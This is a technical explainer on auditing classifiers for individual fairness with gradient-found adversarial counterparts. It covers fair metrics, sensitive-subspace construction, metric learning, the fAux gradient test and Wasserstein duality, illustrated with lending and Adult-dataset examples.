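# Auditing a model's sensitivity with adversarial counterparts found by gradient methods

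## What the audit measures and what it requires

An audit with adversarial counterparts measures how much a model's performance depends on details of its input that should not matter. The auditor takes a real, labelled example, changes it in the direction that makes the model perform worse, keeps the change small under a chosen distance, and compares the model's performance before and after. *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-developed version, which tests whether a model treats similar people alike. A similar method can show whether a model fails under small disturbances.

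Their case study concerns a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from features such as education and weekly working hours. Suppose a lender uses such a model to screen applicants (the numbers here are invented). One applicant earns more than $50,000, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.80. The auditor constructs a second applicant who matches the first in everything a lender has reason to care about, but whose other details are more typical of women's records than men's. The probability drops to 0.40. Nobody with that exact record ever applied, but if somebody did, the model would probably get her wrong, even though she differs from the first applicant only in details the auditor has judged irrelevant.

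Maity and colleagues left race and gender out of the classifier's inputs, but other features can stand in for them. *fAux* (Castiglione, Wu and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to "fairness through unawareness", the rule that a model should not use the protected attribute. The omission also rules out the most obvious test, which is to flip the gender field and see whether the prediction changes, because the inputs have no gender field.

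### Loss, gradients and adversarial examples

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (a list of numbers describing a person, or the pixels of an image) and returns an output $f(x)$, often a probability. The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how badly the output fits the true label $y$. A common loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. In the lending example, the loss is $-\ln 0.80 \approx 0.22$ for the real applicant and $-\ln 0.40 \approx 0.92$ for the constructed one, about four times as much. The loss can also change when the decision doesn't. If the probability given to the true label falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the applicant stays on the same side of a 0.5 cutoff, but the loss grows more than tenfold.

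The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each variable changes, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. In training, an engineer holds the data fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters (its internal numbers), and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An auditor instead holds the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)$. This gradient has one entry for each input feature, and a small enough step along it makes the model do worse on the same label.

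Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this input gradient to make adversarial examples, which differ from real inputs by a small, deliberately worst-case change and which the model gets wrong with high confidence. They explained why such inputs exist using a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score will raise it by $\epsilon m n$. With 1,000 inputs and $m = 0.1$, shifting each input by only 0.01 raises the score by 1. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so the auditor needs the gradient to choose the direction of each shift.

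An adversarial counterpart is an adversarial example that is close to the original input in a particular sense. In a fairness audit, it may differ only in ways connected with protected attributes such as race or sex.

### Individual fairness as a limit on sensitivity

The idea that similar people should receive similar treatment got its standard mathematical form from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. In the notation that later authors use, a model is individually fair if

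$$d_y(f(x_1), f(x_2)) \le L \cdot d_x(x_1, x_2) \quad \text{for all } x_1, x_2.$$

Here $d_x$ is the fair metric, a distance that measures how much two people differ in ways relevant to the task, $d_y$ is a distance between outputs, and $L$ is a positive constant. This requirement is a Lipschitz condition. Dwork and colleagues wrote theirs without $L$, for a classifier that assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes. If $L = 1$ and two applicants are 0.05 apart, their predicted probabilities may differ by at most 0.05, so predictions of 0.80 and 0.40 violate the condition by a wide margin.

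The condition does not require accuracy, so a model that gives everyone the same output satisfies it perfectly. Violations are also defined for pairs, and *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) objects that a list of inconsistent pairs is not a diagnosis for any one person. An audit based on loss partly addresses this objection, since the true label at least shows which of the two predictions is worse.

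The inequality has the same form as a robustness requirement, because both limit how fast the output may change as the input moves. They differ in how they measure distance. For robustness, the auditor normally counts every change to the input, so two inputs are close only if they are nearly identical. Under a fair metric, two people can be close even if they differ in attributes irrelevant to the task, as Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020) stress in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*. Movement along the sensitive subspace, the directions that carry information about protected attributes, may add nothing to the distance.

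An auditor can look for unequal treatment of similar people or for fragility under small changes, and a model can have one fault without the other. For example, suppose a model has two features, $x_1$, which tracks gender, and $x_2$, which is a legitimate predictor. Its output is $\sigma(s)$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ maps a score $s$ to a value between 0 and 1. The fair metric depends only on the difference in $x_2$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, the probability is 0.50.

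- With $s = 0.5x_1 + x_2$, a nudge of 0.1 in $x_1$ moves the probability to 0.51, which is hardly fragile. A move of 4 in $x_1$, say the typical gap between men and women in the data, takes it to 0.88. Those two people are at distance zero, so no value of $L$ can excuse the difference.
- With $s = 40x_2$, gender has no effect whatever, but a nudge of 0.1 in $x_2$ lifts the probability to 0.98. This model satisfies the Lipschitz condition at $L = 10$ and violates it at $L = 1$.

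The second case also shows that "there is some $L$" is a weak demand until somebody names the number.

Most fairness measurement in practice compares groups. Demographic parity, the most widely used criterion, requires roughly equal rates of favourable decisions. For example, a lender that approves 60% of male applicants should approve about 60% of female applicants. An auditor can estimate these rates directly from outputs and group labels. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual fairness has seen less use because somebody first has to specify who is similar to whom.

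Parity can hold even when individuals are treated badly. Dwork and colleagues imagine an organisation that selects the right share of a minority but deliberately picks unqualified members, to build a case for ignoring the group in future. Individual fairness, in turn, does not ensure parity, because the Lipschitz condition allows two groups very different average treatment if the metric places them far apart. Dwork and colleagues proved that the condition guarantees parity only when the Wasserstein distance between the groups (the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other) is small. The two aims can also conflict, because equalising acceptance rates may require a different cutoff for each group, and similar people in different groups can then get different decisions.

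### Why construct counterparts at all

An auditor who looks for unequal treatment among the people already in the data may not find two who match on everything relevant and differ only in race or sex. Common tools instead compare each person's prediction with those of their nearest neighbours and average how closely they agree. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Binita Maity, 2026; not the Maity of the gradient flow test) analyses how unstable this score can be. Noise or a different rescaling of the features can replace one neighbour with another, which changes the audit score even though the model's predictions have not changed. The paper guarantees that a person's neighbours stay the same only when the nearest non-neighbour is farther away than the farthest neighbour by more than four times the largest shift in any record.

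Economists faced a similar difficulty much earlier. Employers observe things about applicants that researchers don't, so a gap between workers who look alike in a survey could always reflect something the survey missed. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided this problem in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) with a correspondence study, a method researchers had mostly used in Britain until then. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, and assigned the names at random. They typically sent four résumés to an advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, with an African-American-sounding name on one of each. The résumés in a batch differed in more than their names, but the comparison was clean because randomisation gave the same résumé sometimes one kind of name and sometimes the other. Applicants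 with White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African-American-sounding names about 15.

Xue and colleagues describe a model audit as a correspondence study of this type. A model is in some ways easier to study, because the auditor can submit the same record twice with one thing changed and be sure that nothing else varied. But Bertrand and Mullainathan fixed the change in advance and measured its average effect, whereas the auditor uses a gradient to search, separately for each record, for the permitted change that raises the model's loss the most. Almost any model's loss will rise somewhat under such a search, so the auditor needs a standard for how large a rise is acceptable.

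Maity and colleagues write that the search can lead to parts of the input space where the model is unfair "even if the audit samples themselves reveal no such violations". Goodfellow and colleagues had compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on naturally occurring data but exposed as a fake at improbable points. But an improbable point may describe a person who could not exist, and Castiglione and colleagues criticize adversarial methods in general, including the gradient flow test, for this risk.

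A search that finds no offending pair does not prove that a model is fair. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes audits, which at modern scale are usually heuristic searches, from formal verification, which can certify that no such pair exists but is limited in the size of model it can handle.

### Counterparts and counterfactual explanations

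Adversarial counterparts are easily confused with counterfactual explanations, which have a similar name and use closely related mathematics for a different purpose. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who was denied a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or see what to change before applying again.

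To find one, a program looks for an input $x'$ that minimises

$$d(x, x') + c \cdot d'(f(x'), y_{\text{des}}),$$

where $y_{\text{des}}$ is the desired output, $d$ and $d'$ are distances, and $c$ sets the price of missing the target. The same formula yields adversarial examples, which has led some researchers to treat the two as one thing under two names. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees: an adversarial example has to be a mistake, measured against the true label, while an explanation has to lie as close as possible to the original. Freiesleben's loan applicant could have succeeded with €5,000 more salary and one fewer outstanding loan. That is an explanation. She could also have succeeded by claiming two more pets than she owns, and that is an adversarial example, since nothing about her has changed except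 the form.

To find an adversarial counterpart, the auditor looks for changes that should make no difference but that raise the model's loss on the true label, whether or not the decision changes. A counterfactual explanation is useful only if the change alters the decision and the person can make it. Earning an extra £15,000 is therefore sensible advice for a loan applicant, but it is useless as an adversarial counterpart because a lender has good reason to distinguish between two people whose incomes differ by that much. A change of race is useless as advice because the applicant can't make it, but it works as a counterpart because race should make no difference to the lender.

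Explanations sometimes reveal evidence of bias. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades, and the search for explanations repeatedly changed Black students' race, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. They add that a search that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove the predictions are independent of race, since each explanation covers only some of the dependencies. Their first run also returned race codes such as 0.3 and −0.4, although only 0 and 1 are meaningful, so they had to add a rule to keep the inputs meaningful. A fairness auditor may well have to do the same.

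### Access, data and a distance

Following a gradient takes more access than outside auditors usually get. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also provides the parameters and therefore the gradients. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) found that recent external audits of leading systems had relied mainly on black-box access, which rules out gradient-based search. It also describes an intermediate arrangement that would allow such a search, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its parameters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it works for every kind of model and shows how the actual system behaves. The two positions are compatible, but the original form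 of the method described here needs more than black-box access. Maity and colleagues accept that the method suits internal investigators best. The earlier test by Xue and colleagues needs only outputs, but it assumes a finite set of possible inputs.

The auditor also needs audit data, meaning labelled examples that were not used to train the model. An ordinary random sample is enough. The auditor uses the labels to compute the loss, and gives each counterpart the same label as its original. This assumes that the changes are irrelevant to the correct label, and the assumption fails if the distance allows an input to change so much that its correct label would change too.

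The audit therefore depends a good deal on the distance, which is the hardest requirement to supply. Dwork and colleagues envisaged that a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. Maity and colleagues leave the choice to the auditor, who may consult an expert or learn a metric from data.

The auditor writes down an objective that rewards a candidate input for higher loss and penalises it for distance from the original. Starting from each example in the audit data, the auditor follows the gradient of that objective uphill for a set time, then divides the loss at the end point by the loss at the start to get the loss ratio. The auditor averages these ratios, tests the average against a tolerance fixed beforehand, and reruns the audit under other settings to see whether the verdict holds.

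## Choosing the distance that defines a counterpart

The same search can yield a fairness audit or a robustness audit, depending on how the auditor defines distance. The search raises the loss as much as it can for the distance it moves, so it moves mostly in directions where changes add little distance. If changes connected with sex add little distance, the audit measures how much the model depends on sex. If the auditor mistakenly defines the distance so that changes in income add little to it, the audit of a lending model will find a strong dependence on income, which is already expected of such a model.

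### Plain and weighted distances

The simplest choice is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between features. Castiglione and colleagues note that some fairness tests use plain norms of this kind. The result depends on the units. Income in dollars will outweigh years of schooling, so auditors usually rescale each feature to standard deviations first. Rescaling doesn't make the distance fair, because two records that differ in everything connected with sex are still far apart, and a search limited to nearby records will never compare them.

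A weighted norm makes some features cheaper than others. Doherty, Wicker and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the general form

$$d(x, x') = \Big(\sum_i \theta_i\,|x_i - x'_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

with each weight $\theta_i$ set according to the feature's correlation with the sensitive attribute. For a fairness audit, a feature closely tied to sex should get a small weight, so that it can move a long way at little cost.

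Weights like these handle features one at a time, but information about sex often sits in a combination of features, each of which gives away little alone. A Mahalanobis distance can price combinations:

$$d^2(x, x') = (x - x')^\top \Sigma\,(x - x').$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ has to be positive semidefinite, so the formula never gives a negative number. It can give zero for two different people, which lets a fairness audit treat people who differ only in a protected attribute as equivalent. This makes $d$ strictly a pseudometric, although researchers call it a "fair metric". The auditor still has to obtain $\Sigma$.

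### Building the sensitive-subspace metric

*Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) introduced the construction that Maity and colleagues later used in their case study. It starts from the observation that if a simple model can predict a person's sex from the rest of their record, its weights point in a direction that carries information about sex.

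1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts sex from the other features. This model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Call the vector of weights $w_{\text{sex}}$. Do the same for race to get $w_{\text{race}}$.
2. Take the span of the two vectors, which is every direction that some mixture of them can produce. This is the sensitive subspace.
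3. Project it out. If $W$ is the matrix with the two weight vectors as its columns, then $P = I - W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top$ removes the part of any vector that lies in the sensitive subspace and leaves the rest alone.
4. Set $d^2(x, x') = \langle x - x', P(x - x')\rangle$, the squared length of whatever remains of the difference between two people.

Yurochkin and colleagues used Adult, the dataset of about 45,000 people behind the income example, and kept race and sex among the classifier's inputs. They therefore added the race and sex coordinates to the subspace along with the regression weights. Maity and colleagues had dropped those two columns, so they needed only the regression weights. Both approaches require the race and sex of the people used to fit the regressions, but Yurochkin and colleagues point out that a small subset of the data is enough, and that neither the model nor its users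 need the information afterwards.

For a small example, suppose that a record holds only weekly hours and years of education, both in standard deviations, and that a regression predicting whether somebody is a man gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.6 (invented, and chosen so that the vector has length 1). Then

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d^2 = (0.6\,\Delta_{\text{hours}} - 0.8\,\Delta_{\text{education}})^2.$$

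| Change in hours | Change in education | Plain distance | Fair distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| −0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 0 |

The last row shows the largest change of the four, but its distance is zero. The audit treats someone who works much longer hours and has much more schooling as the same person, because the two differ exactly along the direction that separates men from women in this data.

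A linear model with weights $\theta_h$ and $\theta_e$ treats people at distance zero alike only if $0.8\,\theta_h + 0.6\,\theta_e = 0$, so a model that rewards long hours has to penalise education, or the metric will count it as unfair. Real datasets have many more features, which makes the condition much looser, with one such equation per protected attribute spread over all the weights. The construction uses no information about the task, so it can't separate a mere proxy for sex from a legitimate predictor that correlates with sex. *Black Loans Matter* (2020), which applies such metrics to lending, presents this as a strength because a classifier trained under one learns to ignore features that correlate with race. An auditor who considers education a fair basis for the decision could leave it out of the regression. The sensitive direction would then be hours alone, and differences in education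 would count in full towards the distance.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a regression gives little weight to a feature if another one already carries the same information. Maity and colleagues kept a column for family relationship, whose values include husband and wife. That column can supply most of the information the regression uses, so the regression may put little weight on, say, occupation. A model that discriminates through occupation would then be harder to catch, since a change in occupation would count almost fully toward the distance.

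### Why the label stays fixed

A labelled example has two parts, and so far the distance covers only the input. Xue and colleagues and Yurochkin and colleagues extend it to the label by making any change of label infinitely expensive:

$$d_z\big((x, y), (x', y')\big) = d_x(x, x') + \infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y \ne y'\}.$$

Without this rule, the search could raise the loss just by swapping the label. For the loan applicant with a loss of 0.22, the swap would raise it to $-\ln 0.20 \approx 1.61$, about seven times as much, without any change to her record, and the auditor would learn nothing about bias.

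The rule also means the audit compares each prediction with the truth, whereas Dwork and colleagues compared two predictions with each other. Yurochkin and colleagues limit the worst-case loss itself, so a model that gives everyone the same answer can fail their definition because it is inaccurate. The loss ratio divides by the starting loss, and for such a model it is exactly 1.

In the two-feature example, however, the free movements could change the right answer. The search could take a well-educated applicant who works long hours and earns over $50,000, sharply cut both her hours and her schooling, and keep the label. A drop in the model's confidence would then be justified. The recorded labels may also be tainted. Castiglione and colleagues mention this as a source of bias that their test does not cover, and no distance on the inputs will reveal it.

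### What a wrong metric does

A metric that ignores too much produces false alarms, because the search can change features that should affect the model's output, while one that ignores too little causes the audit to miss real bias. Maity and colleagues ran a simulation to see how quickly these errors appear.

One experiment used 400 points with two features, drawn from a majority group and a minority group that made up about a tenth of the points. The centres of the two groups are 3 units apart on the first feature and the same on the second. Anyone who knows this can write down the right metric, $d^2 = (x_2 - x_2')^2$, which ignores differences in the first feature. The experiment tested a grid of logistic classifiers whose weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ each ranged from −4 to 4, and rejected a classifier as unfair when a conservative estimate of its average loss ratio exceeded 1.25.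 With the right metric, the verdict depended only on $\theta_1$, as it should, and classifiers passed when $\theta_1$ was within about 1.5 of zero.

Next they rotated the free direction by 5° and then by 10°. The test began to reject some classifiers with large $\theta_2$, but it still picked out $\theta_1 = 0$ as fair. There is a wrinkle here, in that the metric printed for this experiment is

$$d^2 = \Delta_1^2 \sin^2\beta + \Delta_2^2 \cos^2\beta,$$

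where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the differences in the two features. With no cross term, it changes the prices of the two axes but doesn't tilt anything. The reported pattern looks more like the result of a real tilt. If the free direction is $(\cos\beta, \sin\beta)$, the linear models that look perfectly fair are those with $\theta_1 = -\theta_2\tan\beta$. At $\beta = 10°$ and $\theta_2 = 4$ that gives $\theta_1 \approx -0.7$, so the band of passing classifiers slides from roughly ±1.5 to somewhere between −2.2 and 0.8. Zero is still inside. But a classifier with $\theta_1 = 1$, which ought to pass, now fails, and one with $\theta_1 = -2$ gets away with it. On the same rough reckoning, zero itself would drop out at about 21°.

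So the test tolerates small errors in the learned direction, at least with two features and one sensitive direction. On real data, nobody knows how large the angular error is.

Maity and colleagues also proved a general bound. Suppose that $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two metrics that send the same example to counterparts $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$. The theorem assumes that:

- the gradient of the penalised loss under $d_1$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, meaning that it changes at a limited rate as the input moves;
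- the input space has a finite diameter $D$, and both search paths stay inside it;
- the loss is Lipschitz with constant $L_0$ and never falls below some $c > 0$;
- the gradients of $d_1^2$ and $d_2^2$ never differ by more than $D\delta_d$, where $\delta_d$ measures how wrong the metric is.

The two loss ratios for any one example then differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda\,\delta_d}{L}}\;\frac{L_0\,D\,e^{LT}}{c},$$

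where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight and $T$ the flow time. For two Mahalanobis distances one can take $\delta_d = 2\|\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2\|$, twice the largest stretch that the difference between the matrices can produce. A true tilt of 5° or 10° gives $\delta_d$ of about 0.17 or 0.35.

The factor $e^{LT}$ grows exponentially with flow time, so the bound is more useful for showing that the error vanishes than for estimating its size. As $\delta_d$ goes to zero, audits under the learned metric and the right one end up testing the same hypothesis. Maity and colleagues add that the error is negligible next to sampling noise if $\delta_d$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of audit examples. This condition is hard to meet because an estimate based on $m$ records typically has an error of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, so $m$ would have to be far larger than $n^2$. Their Adult study has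 about 9,000 test records, so meeting the condition there would take well over 80 million records to learn the metric.

However, the square-root bound is looser than necessary. The gap $u$ between the two search paths satisfies $u' \le Lu + \lambda D\delta_d$, so $u(T) \le (\lambda D\delta_d/L)(e^{LT} - 1)$. This bound is proportional to $\delta_d$ itself and requires only that $m$ be much larger than $n$. The Adult study doesn't meet that condition either, since it learned the metric from the same test records it audited.

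Xue and colleagues have a matching result for their own statistic, FaiTH, which is the largest rise in average loss that an auditor can cause by moving the data within a budget $\varepsilon$ of average squared distance. If the squared distances under two metrics never differ by more than $\eta D^2$, the two values of the statistic differ by at most

$$\frac{L\,\eta\,D^2}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}.$$

Here $D$ is again the diameter, now under whichever metric makes it larger, and the loss must be bounded and Lipschitz with constant $L$ under both metrics. The $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ appears because one extra unit of budget can raise the loss by at most $L/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, as Yurochkin and colleagues show, following earlier work. Multiplying this rate by the largest error in how much budget a change uses, $\eta D^2$, gives the bound.

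This guarantee is weaker than it looks. Under the same assumptions, a budget of $\varepsilon$ can't raise the average loss by more than $L\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ anyway, so the bound adds something only when $\eta D^2$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. Yurochkin and colleagues trained their Adult model with a budget of 0.001, so $\eta D^2$ would have to be below 0.001. The Lipschitz assumption is a bigger problem. Under the sensitive-subspace metric, some different people are at distance zero, and the assumption then requires the model to have the same loss on them. A model whose losses on them differ is already unfair, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. Maity and colleagues avoid this problem by stating their Lipschitz conditions in the ordinary Euclidean norm.

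### The objection that nobody agrees on a metric

All of this assumes that a right metric exists and that the auditor's metric is close to it. Debarghya Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020), report that critics had dismissed individual fairness as impractical because most tasks have no widely accepted metric. Xue and colleagues call this lack of consensus a critical issue, but they set it aside and assume the metric is given.

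The oldest approach, suggested by Dwork and colleagues, is to ask an expert to define the distance, but an expert's definition can be too specific. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a classifier to label words as positive or negative, using word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words). Personal names should have no effect on sentiment, so any two names should be at distance zero. An ordinary classifier scored names common among white Americans well above names common among Black Americans, with a gap of 7.01. In one version of the fix, the names supplied as expert knowledge were the same 94 used in the evaluation, and the gap fell to 0.11. In another, the researchers took about 11,000 baby names from New York City, found the 50 main directions in which their embeddings vary, and ignored differences along those directions when measuring distance, which reduced the gap to 0.30.

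The expert list does best on that measure, as expected, because it contains the test items. Yurochkin and colleagues then compared the sentences "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food". The gap was 4.10 for the ordinary classifier, 1.11 with the expert list and 0.23 with the baby names. They call the expert list's weaker result on these sentences fairness over-fitting.

The baby names example learns a metric from groups of comparable items, one of the two approaches in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*. If the members of a group are alike in everything relevant, any variation left after subtracting the group's average must be irrelevant, and the main directions of that variation form the sensitive subspace. This approach doesn't require records of race or sex, but someone still has to decide what belongs in a group. The other approach learns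 from pairs of inputs that people have marked as similar or dissimilar.

Other researchers rely more directly on human judgement. Christina Ilvento, in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), proposed approximating the metric by asking people about relative distances, such as whether person A is closer to B or to C. Hanchen Wang and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), tried to learn a metric from absolute ratings because these often exist already, though they accepted that people find relative judgements easier. They used the data behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

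The newest proposal comes from Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*. They object that Ilvento's method needs error-free answers to the comparisons, plus a few numerical distances that people may struggle to give. Their own method uses only the question "is $i$ more similar to $j$ or to $k$?" and allows for mistakes. The expert answers $k$ with probability

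$$\frac{e^{d^2(x_i, x_j)}}{e^{d^2(x_i, x_j)} + e^{d^2(x_i, x_k)}},$$

so if the squared distances to $j$ and $k$ are 2 and 1, the expert gives the right answer, $k$, 73% of the time. An algorithm then looks for the Mahalanobis matrix that best explains the answers. To test it, Olson and colleagues invented a true metric for each dataset, learned an estimate of it, and trained a classifier to be fair under the estimate. The average loss ratio came out almost the same under both metrics, never more than 1% apart.

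This is weaker support than it sounds. All the ratios were close to 1 because the classifiers had been trained to be fair, so there was little room for a difference. Some were slightly below 1, which an exact gradient flow can't produce, since it never lowers the loss. The program also simulated the answers instead of collecting them from people, and it used the same formula that the algorithm assumes. It included each possible question with probability one half, which comes to about 840,000 answers for a synthetic dataset of 120 people.

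Even a perfect version of this method would recover only the opinions of the people who answered. Knowing what a given panel regards as similar is useful to an auditor, but two panels that disagree will produce different metrics, and the same model may pass under one and fail under the other.

### Comparing gradients instead

Castiglione and colleagues respond to the objection by dropping the fair metric. They picture a person's features $x$ as arising from two sources, one unconnected with the protected attribute $c$ and one that $c$ influences. A fair model should not react when only $c$ changes, so their criterion limits the derivative of its output:

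$$\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial c}\right| = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial c}\right| \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a tolerance. The auditor can compute $\partial f/\partial x$ but not $\partial x/\partial c$, which would require knowing how sex or race shapes every other feature. So fAux, their method, works backwards. The auditor trains an auxiliary model $g$ that predicts $c$ from $x$, then inverts it approximately around each person. With a single protected attribute the test becomes

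$$\left|\frac{\nabla f \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right| \le \delta.$$

The left side is large when the changes that raise the model's output also make the auxiliary model more likely to classify a person as, for example, a man. The auditor never constructs a second person, so there is no risk of constructing one who could not exist.

If the auxiliary model is a logistic regression, $\nabla g$ points along the same weight vector that spans the sensitive subspace. In the hours-and-education example, a model that scores people on hours alone has a gradient whose cosine with that vector is 0.8, and the only linear models with a cosine of zero are those that also pass under the fair metric. Castiglione and colleagues use a small neural network instead, so the sensitive direction can differ from person to person, which they say partly explains why their method outperformed linearly weighted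 distances in their experiments. With either auxiliary model, the result still depends on which legitimate features happen to correlate with sex.

Many different changes to a record would shift the predicted sex by the same amount. The inversion picks the smallest by Euclidean distance, so the result depends on how the auditor scaled the features. One variant divides both gradients by their lengths, which helps when some features have much larger ranges than others. But this also discards the gradients' magnitudes, so a model whose output barely changes with any feature can get the worst possible score if its tiny gradient happens to point in the wrong direction.

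The test is also local. It compares people who are infinitesimally close, while an adversarial counterpart may lie several standard deviations away along a sensitive direction. It also needs a fairly strong link between the label and the protected attribute. Castiglione and colleagues built datasets where the strength of this link was known, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test worked well at 0.75 and above, became less reliable at 0.5, and was sometimes no better than guessing at 0.25 or below. It also did worse when the auxiliary model was inaccurate or the audited model had extremely large gradients.

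### Distances in nearest-neighbour audits

Audits that compare each person with their nearest neighbours are more sensitive to small changes in distance. The factor of four in Binita Maity's guarantee for such audits follows from how much these distances can change. Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the largest shift in any record. Two records can each move by $\varepsilon$, so the distance between them changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. In the worst case, a neighbour moves $2\varepsilon$ farther away while an outsider moves $2\varepsilon$ closer. The neighbourhood is therefore sure to stay the same only if the gap between the distances to the farthest neighbour and the nearest outsider is more than $4\varepsilon$. If the gap is 0.3, shifts of 0.05 can't alter the neighbourhood, but shifts of 0.1 might. No smaller multiple of $\varepsilon$ would work for every dataset, since the worst case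 can occur with just three points on a line.

A changed neighbourhood need not change the score much. Maity defines audit volatility as the average absolute change in a person's audit score under random shifts of the data:

$$\kappa_i = \mathbb{E}\,\big|A_i(X) - A_i(X')\big|.$$

If the audit averages over $k$ neighbours and each comparison scores between 0 and 1, $\kappa_i$ is at most the expected number of neighbours that leave or join, divided by $k$. With ten neighbours and shifts of up to 0.2, only 51.5% of neighbourhoods in the COMPAS data stayed intact, compared with 76.5% in Adult. The volatility was still only 0.004 for COMPAS and 0.002 for Adult, far below the theoretical limits of 0.22 and 0.05, evidently because the model gave similar predictions to the replacement neighbours. These results come from random shifts applied to a logistic regression. A model with sharper jumps, or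 deliberately chosen shifts, could produce higher volatility.

Maity counts FaiTH among these neighbourhood averages, but Xue and colleagues define it as a linear program that moves probability between records at a transport cost and doesn't use neighbourhoods. The $4\varepsilon$ condition therefore doesn't apply to FaiTH. It also doesn't apply to the gradient flow test, where a small change in the metric shifts the counterpart gradually.

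## Writing the objective: a smooth loss minus a distance penalty

Once the auditor has a distance, they can ask how badly the model might do on people who closely resemble those in the data. Xue and colleagues ask how far the average loss over a whole population can rise within a budget of $\varepsilon$.

$$\max_{P:\,W(P,P_\star)\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(f(x),y)] - \mathbb{E}_{P_\star}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

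Here $P_\star$ is the distribution the data come from, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, with the squared fair distance as the cost of moving one unit of probability. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the average squared distance moved. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, everybody can move 0.1, or one person in a hundred can move 1 while the rest stay where they are. In practice the auditor replaces $P_\star$ with the audit data, $P_n$, which gives the FaiTH statistic. Yurochkin and colleagues say a model satisfies distributionally robust fairness, for a given $\varepsilon$ and tolerance $\tau$, if the rise measured from a dataset is at most $\tau$.

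The Wasserstein distance lets the auditor construct applicants who aren't in the data. In *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) point out that under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, every distribution near a set of $N$ observations puts all its probability on those same $N$ points. An auditor using that divergence could give more weight to people the model already serves badly, but couldn't construct a new applicant.

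### One budget, one problem per person

The maximum runs over every distribution near the data, which is far too many to search. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved that it equals the solution of a much smaller problem, its dual:

$$\max_{P:\,W(P,P_n)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(x),y)] = \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_x\big\{\ell(f(x),y_i)-\lambda d^2(x,x_i)\big\}\Big\}$$

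In the original problem, only the shared budget links the applicants, since any distance the auditor uses on one is unavailable for the rest. The dual replaces the budget with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of squared distance. For a fixed $\lambda$, the best change to one applicant's input doesn't depend on the changes to the others, so the problem splits into one maximisation per applicant. The outer minimisation then finds the $\lambda$ at which the total squared distance matches the budget. If the budget is large enough to move every applicant to the worst possible input, $\lambda$ is zero.

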